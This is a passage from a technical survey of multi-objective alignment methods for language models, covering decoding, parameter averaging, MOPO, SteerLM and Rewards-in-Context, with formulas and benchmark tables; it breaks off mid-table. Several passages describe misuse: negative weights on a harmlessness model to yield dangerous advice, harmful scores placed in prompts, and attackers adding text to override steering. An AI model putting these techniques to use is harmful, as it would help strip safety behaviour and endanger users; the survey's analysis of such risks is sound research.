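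The shortcut ignores what the models would do next. For a response with two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, the exact probability of starting with $a$ satisfies

$$\pi_w(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_k\pi_k(a\mid x)^{w_k}\;\times\;\sum_b\prod_k\pi_k(b\mid x,a)^{w_k}.$$

The token rule keeps the first factor and drops the second, which is 1 if the models assign the same probabilities to continuations after $a$ and smaller otherwise.

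Suppose both models begin with "First" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. After "First", the helpfulness model gives dangerous instructions with probability 0.99 and safe advice with probability 0.01, while the harmlessness model does the reverse. After "Sorry", the models continue identically. With equal weights, the second factor is 0.199 for "First" and 1 for "Sorry", so the exact optimum starts with "First" only 23% of the time. The token rule picks "First" and then must choose between two continuations, each of which has probability 0.01 under one of the models.

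Picking the top token also means that the method gives one answer per prompt instead of sampling. Finding the most probable response under $\pi_w$ is a reasonable aim, because that response has the highest probability under the reference model among all responses with at least the same weighted score. If another response had an equal or better score and a higher reference probability, it would be more probable under $\pi_w$. But picking the best token at each step doesn't guarantee finding the best response. It also leaves no distribution from which to measure the KL divergence, so the researchers showed sample answers as evidence that the combined models hadn't moved far from the reference model.

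### How well combined models perform

Shi and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B models with PPO. On Reddit summaries, multi-objective decoding generally balanced quality and faithfulness better than rewarded soups and MORLHF. On a dialogue task, it beat rewarded soups for every pair of criteria, and by 12.8% overall when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour had equal weights. MORLHF was better at balancing harmlessness and humour. On BeaverTails, decoding performed slightly worse than MODPO, which trained a separate model for each weight vector.

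They also combined three existing models of different sizes, one specialised through training in coding, one in safety and one in general user preferences. The table shows scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding, and a toxicity measure for which lower is better. The weights are in the same order as the models.

| Model or weights | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
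| Coding model, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| General model, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Roughly equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

With most of the weight on the coding model, the combination did better than any single model at reasoning and coding. Its mathematics score was a third higher than the coding model's, but lower than that of either larger model. With equal weights, the combination was worse at coding than all three models. The exact formula doesn't apply because the coding model had learned from example answers and the models had no common reference model, so these weights have to be found by trial and error.

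The method also works with negative weights, so someone with access to a harmlessness model's token probabilities can use them to make another model more harmful, without training a harmful model. In the repair example, a weight of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness would make the combined model give full instructions 98.7% of the time. When Shi and colleagues used weights of 5 and −4 on the BeaverTails models, the combined model gave enthusiastic advice when asked about burning down a house.

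### Rewarded and personalised soups

Running several models for every token is expensive. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, instead average the models' parameters with the chosen weights:

$$\theta=\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k.$$

Rewarded soups averages the models' parameters to produce a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. If only the last layer differs between the models, and that layer is linear, averaging its parameters has the same effect as averaging the logits, so rewarded soups and token-by-token decoding give identical results. In deeper networks, the logits aren't a linear function of the parameters, so this equivalence no longer holds.

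Shi and colleagues use a small two-layer network to prove that averaging models' parameters can fail to reach the weighted optimum. Each of three criteria rewards a different response with 1 point, and the reference model gives the three responses equally often. The network calculates each response's logit by multiplying a parameter in the first layer by one in the second. In the model trained for a given response, both of that response's parameters are 1, and the others are 0. Averaging two of these models with equal weights makes both parameters 1/2 for each of the two rewarded responses, so their logits are 1/4, whereas the weighted optimum has logits of 1/2. At $\beta=1$, the averaged model gives each of these responses 36.0% of the time instead of 38.4%.

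Different averaging weights can't always correct this. If the criteria have weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, no average of the three models reaches the optimum.

Averaging also depends on how a network stores what it has learned. Flipping the signs of two matching parameter matrices in an attention layer doesn't change the model's behaviour, because the signs cancel. But averaging the original with the flipped version would reduce both matrices to zero and break the layer. Rewarded soups therefore require models with the same architecture and starting point, and work best when training hasn't moved their parameters far apart. Even then, whether the averaged model performs well has to be tested.

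The main evidence in favour comes from *Personalized Soups*, by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023). They defined six preferences in three opposing pairs, such as answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, and concise or detailed answers. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model for each preference, with GPT-4 as the labeller, and averaged three models at a time to serve eight kinds of user. The strongest alternative was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences written in the prompt.

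GPT-4 and human judges disagreed about which was better. The figures are win rates excluding ties, and those in the first two rows are averages over all the other methods.

| | GPT-4 | 24 human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Single model with prompts | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Soups against the single model | 53.0% | 43.8% |

The human evaluation deserves more weight than GPT-4's, since GPT-4 had also labelled the training data. The test set had only 50 prompts, which the researchers also used to choose which version of each model to keep. Still, the soups beat ordinary RLHF and prompting without extra training in both evaluations, so averaging preserved much of what the separate models had learned.

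Soups are also easy to extend. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of combinations rose from 8 to 16. Extending the soups took two new models, while the single model had to be retrained on everything. Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred the soups in 59.1% of comparisons, but Jang and colleagues didn't repeat this test with human judges.

In direct comparisons, MODPO and multi-objective decoding, which are closer to the exact formula than soups are, generally reached better fronts. With weights of 5 and −4, the soup repeated one word over and over, while decoding still produced fluent text. Those weights are extreme, but the failure is what one would expect from a method that works only near the models it averages.

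### MOPO and minimum win rates

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, point out that few users can say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means. Their method, MOPO, improves one main criterion while keeping the others above set floors. Like IPO, it uses win rates instead of Bradley-Terry scores. If $B_k(x,y)$ is a response's average win rate, or Borda count, on criterion $k$, and criterion 1 is the main one, the problem is

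$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[B_1(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[B_k(x,y)]\ge b_k\;\text{ for }k\ge2.$$

MOPO adjusts a multiplier $\lambda_k$ for each floor during training, as Safe RLHF does. For given multipliers, the solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{B_1(x,y)+\sum_{k\ge2}\lambda_k B_k(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

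In the repair example, suppose that rival responses come from the reference model and $\beta=0.1$. Optimising helpfulness alone gives a model that answers A 94% of the time. It wins 65% of helpfulness comparisons with the reference model but only 34% of harmlessness comparisons. Winning half of the harmlessness comparisons requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.90. A, B and C then have probabilities of 0.46, 0.18 and 0.35, and the helpfulness win rate falls to 51.5%.

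Win rates make the floors easier to interpret. Preference pairs alone don't show where zero lies on a harmlessness scale, which is why Safe RLHF needed extra safety labels, but a 50% win rate always means "as good as the responses in the comparison". Because this standard is relative, a model can meet the floor and still be dangerous if those responses are mostly dangerous. Like the limit in Safe RLHF, the floor applies only to the average, not to each answer.

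Agnihotri and colleagues argue that methods based on a single weighted reward can't recover the whole Pareto front. But their own solution is the optimum for a weighted sum of win rates, with weights of 1 and $\lambda_k$. MOPO changes how the developer chooses a point on the front, and it uses win rates instead of rewards.

They also criticise running DPO only on pairs where the labels for both criteria agree, since this discards the trade-offs. That is right if labels are consistent. In the repair example, every pair is a conflicting pair, so there would be nothing left to train on. But their synthetic test draws each label at random under Bradley-Terry, and then some labels agree by chance. The odds that both favour A over C, relative to both favouring C, are

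$$\frac{\sigma(1)\,\sigma(-1.5)}{\sigma(-1)\,\sigma(1.5)}=e^{1-1.5}=e^{-0.5}.$$

DPO on the agreeing labels therefore learns the sum of the two rewards. With unlimited data, it reaches the equal-weight optimum for half the KL penalty. This is one point on the Pareto front, and the method doesn't let users choose other weights.

### MOPO in practice

MOPO estimates how much more likely each recorded response should become, then trains the language model to imitate the responses, weighting each by its estimate. It needs no reward model or new responses. With limited data, a criterion can appear safely above its floor by chance, so MOPO applies the floor to a pessimistic estimate that gives more weight to cases that score poorly on that criterion.

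The practical version departs further from the formula. Every 500 steps, the algorithm replaces the reference model with the trained model as it stood 500 steps earlier, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the final model close to the original. Developers rarely know which floors are achievable, so the algorithm sets each one at 99.95% of that criterion's recent level. Over 10,000 steps, this allows a floor to fall by about 1%. This protects the secondary criteria from getting much worse but doesn't guarantee a standard chosen in advance.

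Agnihotri and colleagues compared MOPO with several alternatives on five language models. The alternatives included Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which puts scores in the prompt, and PARM, which trains one reward model for all the criteria. The table shows average normalised rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness on two of the models, each over five runs.

| Method | Zephyr-7B, helpfulness | Zephyr-7B, harmlessness | Mistral-7B, helpfulness | Mistral-7B, harmlessness |
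|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiC | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| PARM | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| MODPO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| DPO on agreeing pairs | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| MOPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

MOPO was clearly ahead on Zephyr but not on Mistral, where PARM did at least as well. With three criteria on Zephyr, MOPO had the best scores among the multi-objective methods for helpfulness and humour, but PARM was better on harmlessness. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.02 and 0.05, so the smaller differences may be noise.

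The comparison with MODPO is hard to trust. The listed training settings include a PPO step for MODPO, although the method was designed to avoid reinforcement learning. MODPO also took 5.7 hours to train, compared with 5.1 for RLHF and 4.1 for MOPO, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found MODPO much faster than RLHF. The baseline may therefore have differed from the MODPO they described.

### Models, data and running costs

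| Method | Models to train | Data | Cost at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | One for each weight vector, plus reward models for the other criteria | Pairs judged on one criterion, and scores for the rest | One model |
| Multi-objective decoding | One for each criterion | Whatever each model's own training needs | Every model runs for every token |
| Rewarded soups | One for each criterion, from the same starting point | Whatever each model's own training needs | One model, after averaging |
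| MOPO | One for each set of floors | Pairs judged on every criterion | One model |

MOPO has the strictest data requirement, because each pair needs a label for every criterion. The other methods can learn helpfulness from one dataset and harmlessness from another. Agnihotri and colleagues also describe a version of MOPO with a shared network and a separate output layer for each possible main criterion, so a user can change the main criterion without loading another model.

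If a developer already knows the weights, MODPO is the most direct choice, since it trains for exactly those weights and adds no computation at inference. Multi-objective decoding makes more sense while the weights are still undecided, because trying new ones takes no training. Shi and colleagues reduced the memory it needs by using models that share most of their parameters and differ only in small add-on modules. Decoding can also serve users with different weights from the same set of models, whereas soups need a separately averaged copy for each weight vector in use.

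## Training a model to follow requested scores

Conditional training puts extra information into the input of a single model, so that someone can change its behaviour at the time of use without training, averaging or combining several models. That information can be any of the following:

- The score a response achieved, such as 9 for quality.
- The outcome of a comparison, such as whether the response won.
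- A weight vector, such as 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. *Conditioned Language Policy* is one framework for training models with adjustable trade-offs.
- The context or the person, such as the user's profession.

Achieved scores are easier to train on than weight vectors. A score describes a finished response, so a model can learn what the score means through supervised fine-tuning alone, by imitating responses that received it. A weight vector sets how much each objective matters, and the same weights can accompany a good or a bad response, so training also needs a rule that connects the weights with better responses.

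### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, developed a method of this kind at Nvidia. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict scores. It reads a prompt and a response, and gives the response a score from 0 to 9 on each of seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. The training data came from Open Assistant, a public dataset of about 48,800 conversations that people had rated.
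2. Use this model to score every response in the training data, including 348,600 conversations from Anthropic that had no such ratings.
3. Fine-tune a language model on all the responses, with their scores written into the input.
4. Ask the new model for responses of quality 9, score what it produces, and fine-tune it again on those responses.

If $s$ is the list of scores, step 3 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,s,y)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,s)\big].$$

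Bad responses are useful here because they are correct examples of what a low score means. Likewise, if the requested score in step 4 is 9 but the response scores 5, the response goes back into training labelled 5.

When using the model, the researchers requested scores of 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else. GPT-4 then graded a 43-billion-parameter model's answers to 80 prompts. The table shows the model's total score relative to ChatGPT 3.5's as the researchers added each part of the method.

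| Training | Relative score |
|---|---|
| No scores in the input | 79.7% |
| Scores from human annotators | 96.2% |
| Further training on 3,400 top-rated responses | 98.1% |
| Predicted scores instead of human ones | 102.7% |
| More data, mostly Anthropic's | 103.7% |
| Step 4 | 104.2% |

Most of the gain came from including scores in the input. Step 4, which most resembles reinforcement learning, added only half a point, which means little on 80 prompts. GPT-4 also tends to rate long answers higher, and SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's. Twelve human judges who didn't know which model wrote each answer also ranked SteerLM first, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

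The model's outputs changed in the requested direction, though not always by much. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke bad answers, raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 raised measured toxicity from 0.063 to 0.104, on a scale from 0 to 1. ChatGPT scored 0.066. Dong and colleagues point out that malicious users could exploit such a setting, and suggest letting most users control only some of the attributes.

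### The link to RLHF

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss above is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of responses that received each score. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be how often response $y$ follows prompt $x$ in the training data, whatever its score. Bayes' rule then gives the ideal conditional model:

$$\pi(y\mid x,s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(s\mid x,y)}{P(s\mid x)}.$$

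$P(s\mid x,y)$ is the chance that response $y$ to prompt $x$ gets score $s$, and $P(s\mid x)$ is the share of all responses to $x$ that get that score. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues derive the same formula for reinforcement learning in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022). The "return" is the total reward over a task. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a version for continuous returns, which uses probability densities instead of probabilities.

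To connect this with RLHF, take the KL-penalised optimum that Rafailov and colleagues derive and choose the reward $r(x,y)=\beta\log P(s\mid x,y)$. The exponential in the optimum becomes

$$e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=P(s\mid x,y),$$

so the optimum is the reference probability times $P(s\mid x,y)$, normalised. That is the conditional model. The normalising constant $Z(x)$, which is so hard to compute in RLHF, turns out to be $P(s\mid x)$.

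Suppose that in the electrical-repair example labellers mark each response "high" or "low", and that they mark A "high" with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.5. Requesting "high" gives these probabilities:

| Response | Reference | Chance of "high" | Product | Conditional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.776 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.052 |
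| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.172 |

The penalty strength $\beta$ has cancelled out, so the developer can't lower it to get a stronger effect. How far the model moves depends on how sharply the labels separate good responses from bad ones. If the developer ran RLHF with $\log P(\text{high}\mid x,y)$ as the reward, setting $\beta=0.5$ would square each response's chance of "high", and A, B and C would get probabilities of 0.884, 0.007 and 0.109. Conditional training could reach the same result by collecting two independent labels for each response and requesting "high" on both.

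The reference distribution in the formula is the distribution of the training data, which may differ from that of the model before fine-tuning. SteerLM's data came from volunteers and other models, so nothing in the method keeps the trained model near its starting point. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), which puts written feedback in the input instead of scores, reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the supervised model and had very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

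The other caveat is that the two methods can give different results when the model can't represent the optimum, $\pi^*$. Supervised training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, whereas RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Both are zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. Otherwise, supervised training tends to cover everything the optimum might produce, and so also produces some responses it shouldn't, while RLHF tends to concentrate on a few good ones.

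### Noisy labels and lucky scores

If a random 20% of the "high" and "low" labels are wrong, a response that deserves "high" with probability $P$ gets that label with probability $0.2+0.6P$. The chances of a "high" label for A, B and C become 0.74, 0.26 and 0.50, and the conditional model gives them probabilities of 0.675, 0.142 and 0.182. Label noise pulls the model back towards the reference, and if 50% of the labels were flipped, the model would match the reference exactly.

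Label noise also limits how much a request can change the model's responses. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, every response's chance of being labelled "high" lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. Requesting "high" can therefore multiply the odds between two responses by at most $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which is 4 at 20% flips. Noise limits RLHF less because the developer can lower $\beta$. With the noisy labels as the reward and $\beta=0.5$, A's probability would be 0.796, slightly higher than conditional training achieves with perfect labels.

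Disagreement among raters causes a different problem. Suppose 30% of people rate response X at 4 out of 4 and the rest rate it at 0, while everyone rates response Y at 3. Only X ever scores 4, so a model trained on individual ratings and asked for a 4 will always answer X, even though X averages 1.2 and Y averages 3. Asking for the top score selects the response most likely to get that score, which may not be the best response.

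Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a similar example with random rewards, where one action reliably gives a reward slightly below 1 and another occasionally gives 1 but usually gives 0. Requesting a return of 1 makes the policy choose the second action every time. Lowering the requested return would fix that case, but not others. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded successes, so a policy asked to succeed will choose each one half the time.

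Their main theorem says when requests do work. It covers tasks of $H$ steps and makes three assumptions:

- At least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded attempts achieved the requested return, whatever the starting point.
- At each step, the outcome departs from a fixed rule with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- The request goes down by the amount of reward already received.

The policy's average return then falls short of the request by at most

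$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2.$$

This assumption holds when a language model writes one response and a fixed reward model scores it. Adding a given token always produces the same text, and the same response always gets the same score, so $\varepsilon=0$ and the ideal conditional model achieves exactly the score the user requests. The assumption fails when scores come from individual human ratings or depend on what the user says next in a conversation.

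This may help explain why SteerLM did better with predicted scores than with human ones. Dong and colleagues credit the prediction model with removing noise and evening out differences between strict and lenient annotators. A response also no longer gets a top score just because an enthusiastic annotator rated it. But the data also no longer show when, for example, 30% of people loved a response.

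### Requests that the data don't support

With limited data, requests for rare scores are harder to learn. The finite-data bound in Brandfonbrener and colleagues grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$ and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of recorded attempts, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. In one of their examples, useful returns become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer, even though nothing in the task is random.

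The method's underlying weakness is that it learns from whole attempts. Some reinforcement learning algorithms can combine the good start of one recorded attempt with the good ending of another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned learning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data.

If no response in the data has the requested score, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and the model's output depends entirely on how it generalises. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance followed the requested return up to roughly the best return in the dataset, then dropped sharply. The size of the drop depended on data quality and policy design.

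With several criteria, a combination of scores can be missing from the training data even when each score is common. In the repair example, A scores 2 for helpfulness and B scores 2 for harmlessness, but no response scores 2 on both. A model asked for both might produce the compromise C, mix A and B, or write something worse than all three, and the formula does not determine which.

Many methods sort scores into bins and then request the top one, which limits how far the model can improve even when the request is well supported by the training data. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that this only teaches the model to imitate the average response in that bin. The Bayes formula gives a similar result. With a fixed scoring rule, the conditional model is the reference distribution restricted to the top bin, so it has no preference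 for better responses within the bin. If a fifth of the responses to a prompt fall in the top bin, requesting that bin can move the model no further from the reference than a KL divergence of $\log5=1.61$.

Li and colleagues replace "in this bin" with "at least this score", so a response in the third bin serves as an example for the first three thresholds. They drop thresholds below the median, since nobody will request them. They write the goals in plain language, such as an instruction to keep the non-toxicity score above 0.85. They tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct for non-toxic text, code and recommendations, and report that it consistently beat standard offline fine-tuning.

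However, "at least the top threshold" and "in the top bin" select the same responses, so an ideal model would behave identically under both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the top examples don't change, but argue that a real model shares what it learns across thresholds, so it can learn what improvement looks like and extrapolate from it. Any gain must come from that kind of generalisation, which failed in the reinforcement learning tests when requests went beyond the data.

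### SteerLM 2.0

The original SteerLM trains on scored responses but never checks that the finished model delivers the scores people request. Wang and colleagues, in the HelpSteer2 paper, use Bayes' rule to correct this. SteerLM 2.0 takes the distribution

$$P(y\mid x,s)\propto P(s\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$$

as its target, with $P(y\mid x)$ coming from an ordinary fine-tuned model and $P(s\mid x,y)$ from a reward model.

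The reward model gives a single number for each criterion, as in *HelpSteer* (2023). *HelpSteer* replaced SteerLM's text-generating predictor with one that outputs numbers directly. SteerLM 2.0 needs a probability for each possible rating, so it spreads each prediction over nearby ratings with a beta distribution, a bell-like curve on a fixed interval. The researchers chose the curve's width to match the spread of the training labels.

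The method then samples ten responses to each prompt from the original SteerLM model $Q'$. It gives response $y_i$ two weights,

$$w_i=\frac{P(s\mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i\mid x)}{Q'(y_i\mid x,s)},\qquad b_i=\frac{Q_\theta(y_i\mid x,s)}{Q'(y_i\mid x,s)},$$

where $Q_\theta$ is the model in training. After scaling each set of weights to add up to 1, training raises the log-probability of a response in proportion to $w_i-b_i$, or lowers it if the difference is negative.

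Suppose the target for the repair prompt is the conditional model from before, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.776, 0.052 and 0.172, while the original SteerLM model gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Ten typical samples from the original model contain six As, two Bs and two Cs. At the start $Q_\theta=Q'$, so every scaled $b_i$ is 0.1. The scaled $w_i$ is 0.129 for each A, 0.026 for each B and 0.086 for each C. The update therefore makes A more likely, B much less likely and C slightly less likely, and updates stop once the model matches the target. Plain supervised fine-tuning would train the model to imitate all ten samples.

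A given score must also represent the same quality on every prompt. Wang and colleagues warn that Bradley-Terry rewards don't guarantee this, so they trained the reward model on HelpSteer2's ratings instead.

Separate ratings also made it possible to request good answers without requesting long ones. HelpSteer2 requested the maximum score of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but only 2 for complexity and verbosity. The earlier HelpSteer work had requested 4 for all five. HelpSteer2's responses are about three times as long as HelpSteer's, and requesting maximum verbosity on that scale made the answers worse.

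### DPO, PPO and SteerLM on HelpSteer2

In June 2024, Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 70B, a few months before the HelpSteer2-Preference comparison in which REINFORCE did well.

| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
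| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT-Bench, DPO on Arena Hard and TruthfulQA (a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions), and PPO on AlpacaEval. The 95% intervals on Arena Hard were 39.5 to 44.1 for DPO, 37.5 to 41.9 for PPO and 36.9 to 41.5 for SteerLM 2.0. These intervals overlap, and all three contain the score of the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

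SteerLM 2.0's lead on MT-Bench is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of each model to keep, which tends to inflate the scores. PPO's drop on TruthfulQA is larger and harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

The methods also learned from different data. DPO used 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2, with the more helpful response as the winner. PPO used HelpSteer2's prompts and a weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence. SteerLM used a separate set of 100,000 conversations, most of them written by strong models, with requested values for all five criteria. The table therefore compares three training recipes and gives little evidence about the effect of conditioning itself.

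A smaller experiment is more informative about that. When the researchers fine-tuned only on Open Assistant, where the volunteers' answers vary widely in quality, adding SteerLM's scores raised MT-Bench from 6.75 to 7.44 and Arena Hard from 9.8 to 19.2. On the stronger conversations, adding the scores raised MT-Bench by 0.21 and left Arena Hard about the same. This fits the Bayes formula, because requesting a good response hardly changes the distribution if nearly every response in the data is good.

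### Rewards-in-Context

SteerLM's users choose the scores directly. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed Rewards-in-Context so that users choose weights instead, as in MORLHF, but only one model has to be trained.

Bayes' rule shows how requests on several criteria combine. If the labels for two criteria are independent once the response is fixed, then

$$\log P(s_1,s_2\mid x,y)=\log P(s_1\mid x,y)+\log P(s_2\mid x,y).$$

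Requesting "high" on both is therefore like MORLHF with equal weights on two log-probabilities. Suppose labellers mark A, B and C "high" for harmlessness with probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, and for helpfulness with the same probabilities as before. Requesting "high" on both gives A a probability of 0.296, B 0.178 and C 0.526, so the compromise, C, is the most likely.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) scores each response with fixed reward models, so the responses that match a request are those with the requested scores. A model trained this way can't interpret preference weights directly. RiC therefore needs a way to convert weights into requested scores, and enough good responses in its training data to support those requests.

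RiC's training begins much as SteerLM's does. Reward models score every response in the dataset. RiC then rescales the scores for each criterion to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounds them to one decimal place and adds them to the prompt. Rescaling puts the criteria on a similar scale, but it doesn't remove the kind of differences between prompts that Wang and colleagues warn about.

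The online stage is meant to fill in the missing combinations of scores. In Anthropic's data, most responses had middling scores on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and very few scored well on both. For each of 20,000 prompts, RiC requests the highest score on every criterion except one, and a random score on that one. Reward models score the results, and RiC keeps any response above the 70th percentile on at least one criterion. A very helpful but harmful response is kept because it may lie at one end of the Pareto front. Fine-tuning then continues on these responses, mixed with original responses that pass the same test. This adds better examples of trade-offs that the model can already produce, but it can't create a response that is both fully helpful and fully harmless if none exists.

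### From weights to requested scores

One way to turn a weight into a requested score is to treat it as a position between the lowest and highest scores in the data, so that a weight of 0.7 becomes a request for a score 70% of the way up. With this method, weighting two criteria equally at 0.5 means requesting a score only halfway up the range on each, even if better combinations are available.

Yang and colleagues instead imagine a simple trade-off curve and find the best point on it for the given weights. Let $z_i$ be the requested position on criterion $i$, from 0 to 1. They maximise $\sum_i w_iz_i$ subject to a limit on the combined size of the requests, which for two criteria and $p=2$ is the quarter circle $z_1^2+z_2^2\le1$. The solution is

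$$z_i=\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}.$$

As $p$ grows, the quarter circle bulges out into a square, and the best point becomes the corner, where every request is at the maximum. That would ignore the weights, so for this case RiC uses a rule of thumb with $N$ criteria:

$$z_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }w_i\ge1/N,\\Nw_i&\text{if }w_i<1/N.\end{cases}$$

The three rules make quite different requests:

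| Weights | Proportional | Quarter circle | RiC's default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.92 and 0.39 | 1 and 0.6 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.99 and 0.11 | 1 and 0.2 |

In tests, the last two rules performed about equally well and both beat the proportional one.

Neither curve comes from the data, however. The calculation assumes a shape for the trade-off and that the score obtained on each criterion depends only on the score requested for it. A weight of 0.7 in RiC therefore doesn't lead to the same model as a weight of 0.7 in MORLHF, even in theory, and the developer has to measure what each weight does. When the weights are equal, the default rule also sets the request to the highest available score on every criterion, a combination for which supporting data are likely to be scarcest.

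### RiC against MORLHF and rewarded soups

Yang and colleagues tested RiC on Llama-2 7B with two tasks. On Anthropic's dialogue data, they traded off helpfulness against harmlessness and then against humour. On Reddit summaries, they traded off each of two measures of human preference against faithfulness to the original post. In these tests, RiC achieved better trade-offs than MORLHF, which beat rewarded soups, the method that averages models' parameters. With three criteria, RiC gave the most balanced scores. The researchers also used RiC to trade off beauty against ease of compression in an image generator.

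It was much cheaper too:

| Method | GPU-hours, two criteria |
|---|---|
| MORLHF, five weight vectors | 1,477 |
| Rewarded soups | 623 |
| RiC without the online stage | 54 |
| RiC with two online rounds | 153 |

RiC's saving in compute grows with the number of weight vectors the developer needs. MORLHF took about 295 GPU-hours for each vector, so RiC would have needed roughly half as many GPU-hours as MORLHF for one vector and a tenth as many for five.

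The quality comparison is less clear-cut. Yang and colleagues suggest that RiC had a large lead on summaries because it started from the base model, whose output was already faithful to the posts. MORLHF and rewarded soups started from a version fine-tuned on preferred summaries, which had become less faithful, and they struggled to regain that faithfulness. RiC's lead may therefore be due to its starting point as much as to conditioning. The reward models that labelled the training data also scored the results, so the tests can't detect whether any of the methods exploited those models' mistakes. RiC also scored below MOPO in Agnihotri and colleagues' later tests.

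RiC has the same safety problem as SteerLM. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could put harmful scores in the prompt, and they recommend additional checks and filters. It would be safer for the service to write the scores itself and prevent users from editing them, but a user's message might still outweigh the scores.

### Conditioning from the start of training

A score in the prompt is text, so other text can counteract it. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by conditioning the model during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They build on Korbak and colleagues (2023), who labelled segments of pretraining text as good or bad. Requesting "good" reduced undesirable output without much harm to the model's other abilities.

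Castillo and colleagues explain the problem with an ordinary model that has learned from both Wikipedia and Reddit. If $f$ is the source and $c$ the text so far, the model's prediction for the next token $t$ is

$$p(t\mid c)=\sum_f p(t\mid c,f)\,p(f\mid c).$$

The model has to infer the source from the text, so a few Reddit-like sentences can make it write like Reddit. If the source is a separate input, the term $p(f\mid c)$ drops out, and whoever writes the text no longer controls which source the model imitates.

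Their model, Mancelle-3B, has 844 such inputs. The researchers derived them from the features of a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret. During pretraining, a separate network identifies the features in the upcoming segment of text and passes them to the part that writes. Information flows only in that direction, so the text can't alter the features. The researchers also spliced documents together so that the next segment would be hard to guess from the previous one and the model would have to rely on the features. When the user doesn't set the features, the model predicts them itself.

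To test how well this control holds up, the researchers made models express a given concept, then let attackers add text to the instructions to stop the models from expressing it. One attacker was a language model that revised its wording up to eight times, and another was trained with reinforcement learning. For comparison, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size, to express the concept in response to either SteerLM-style feature levels in its prompt or a plain instruction.

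| Method | Concept score kept after rewording | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
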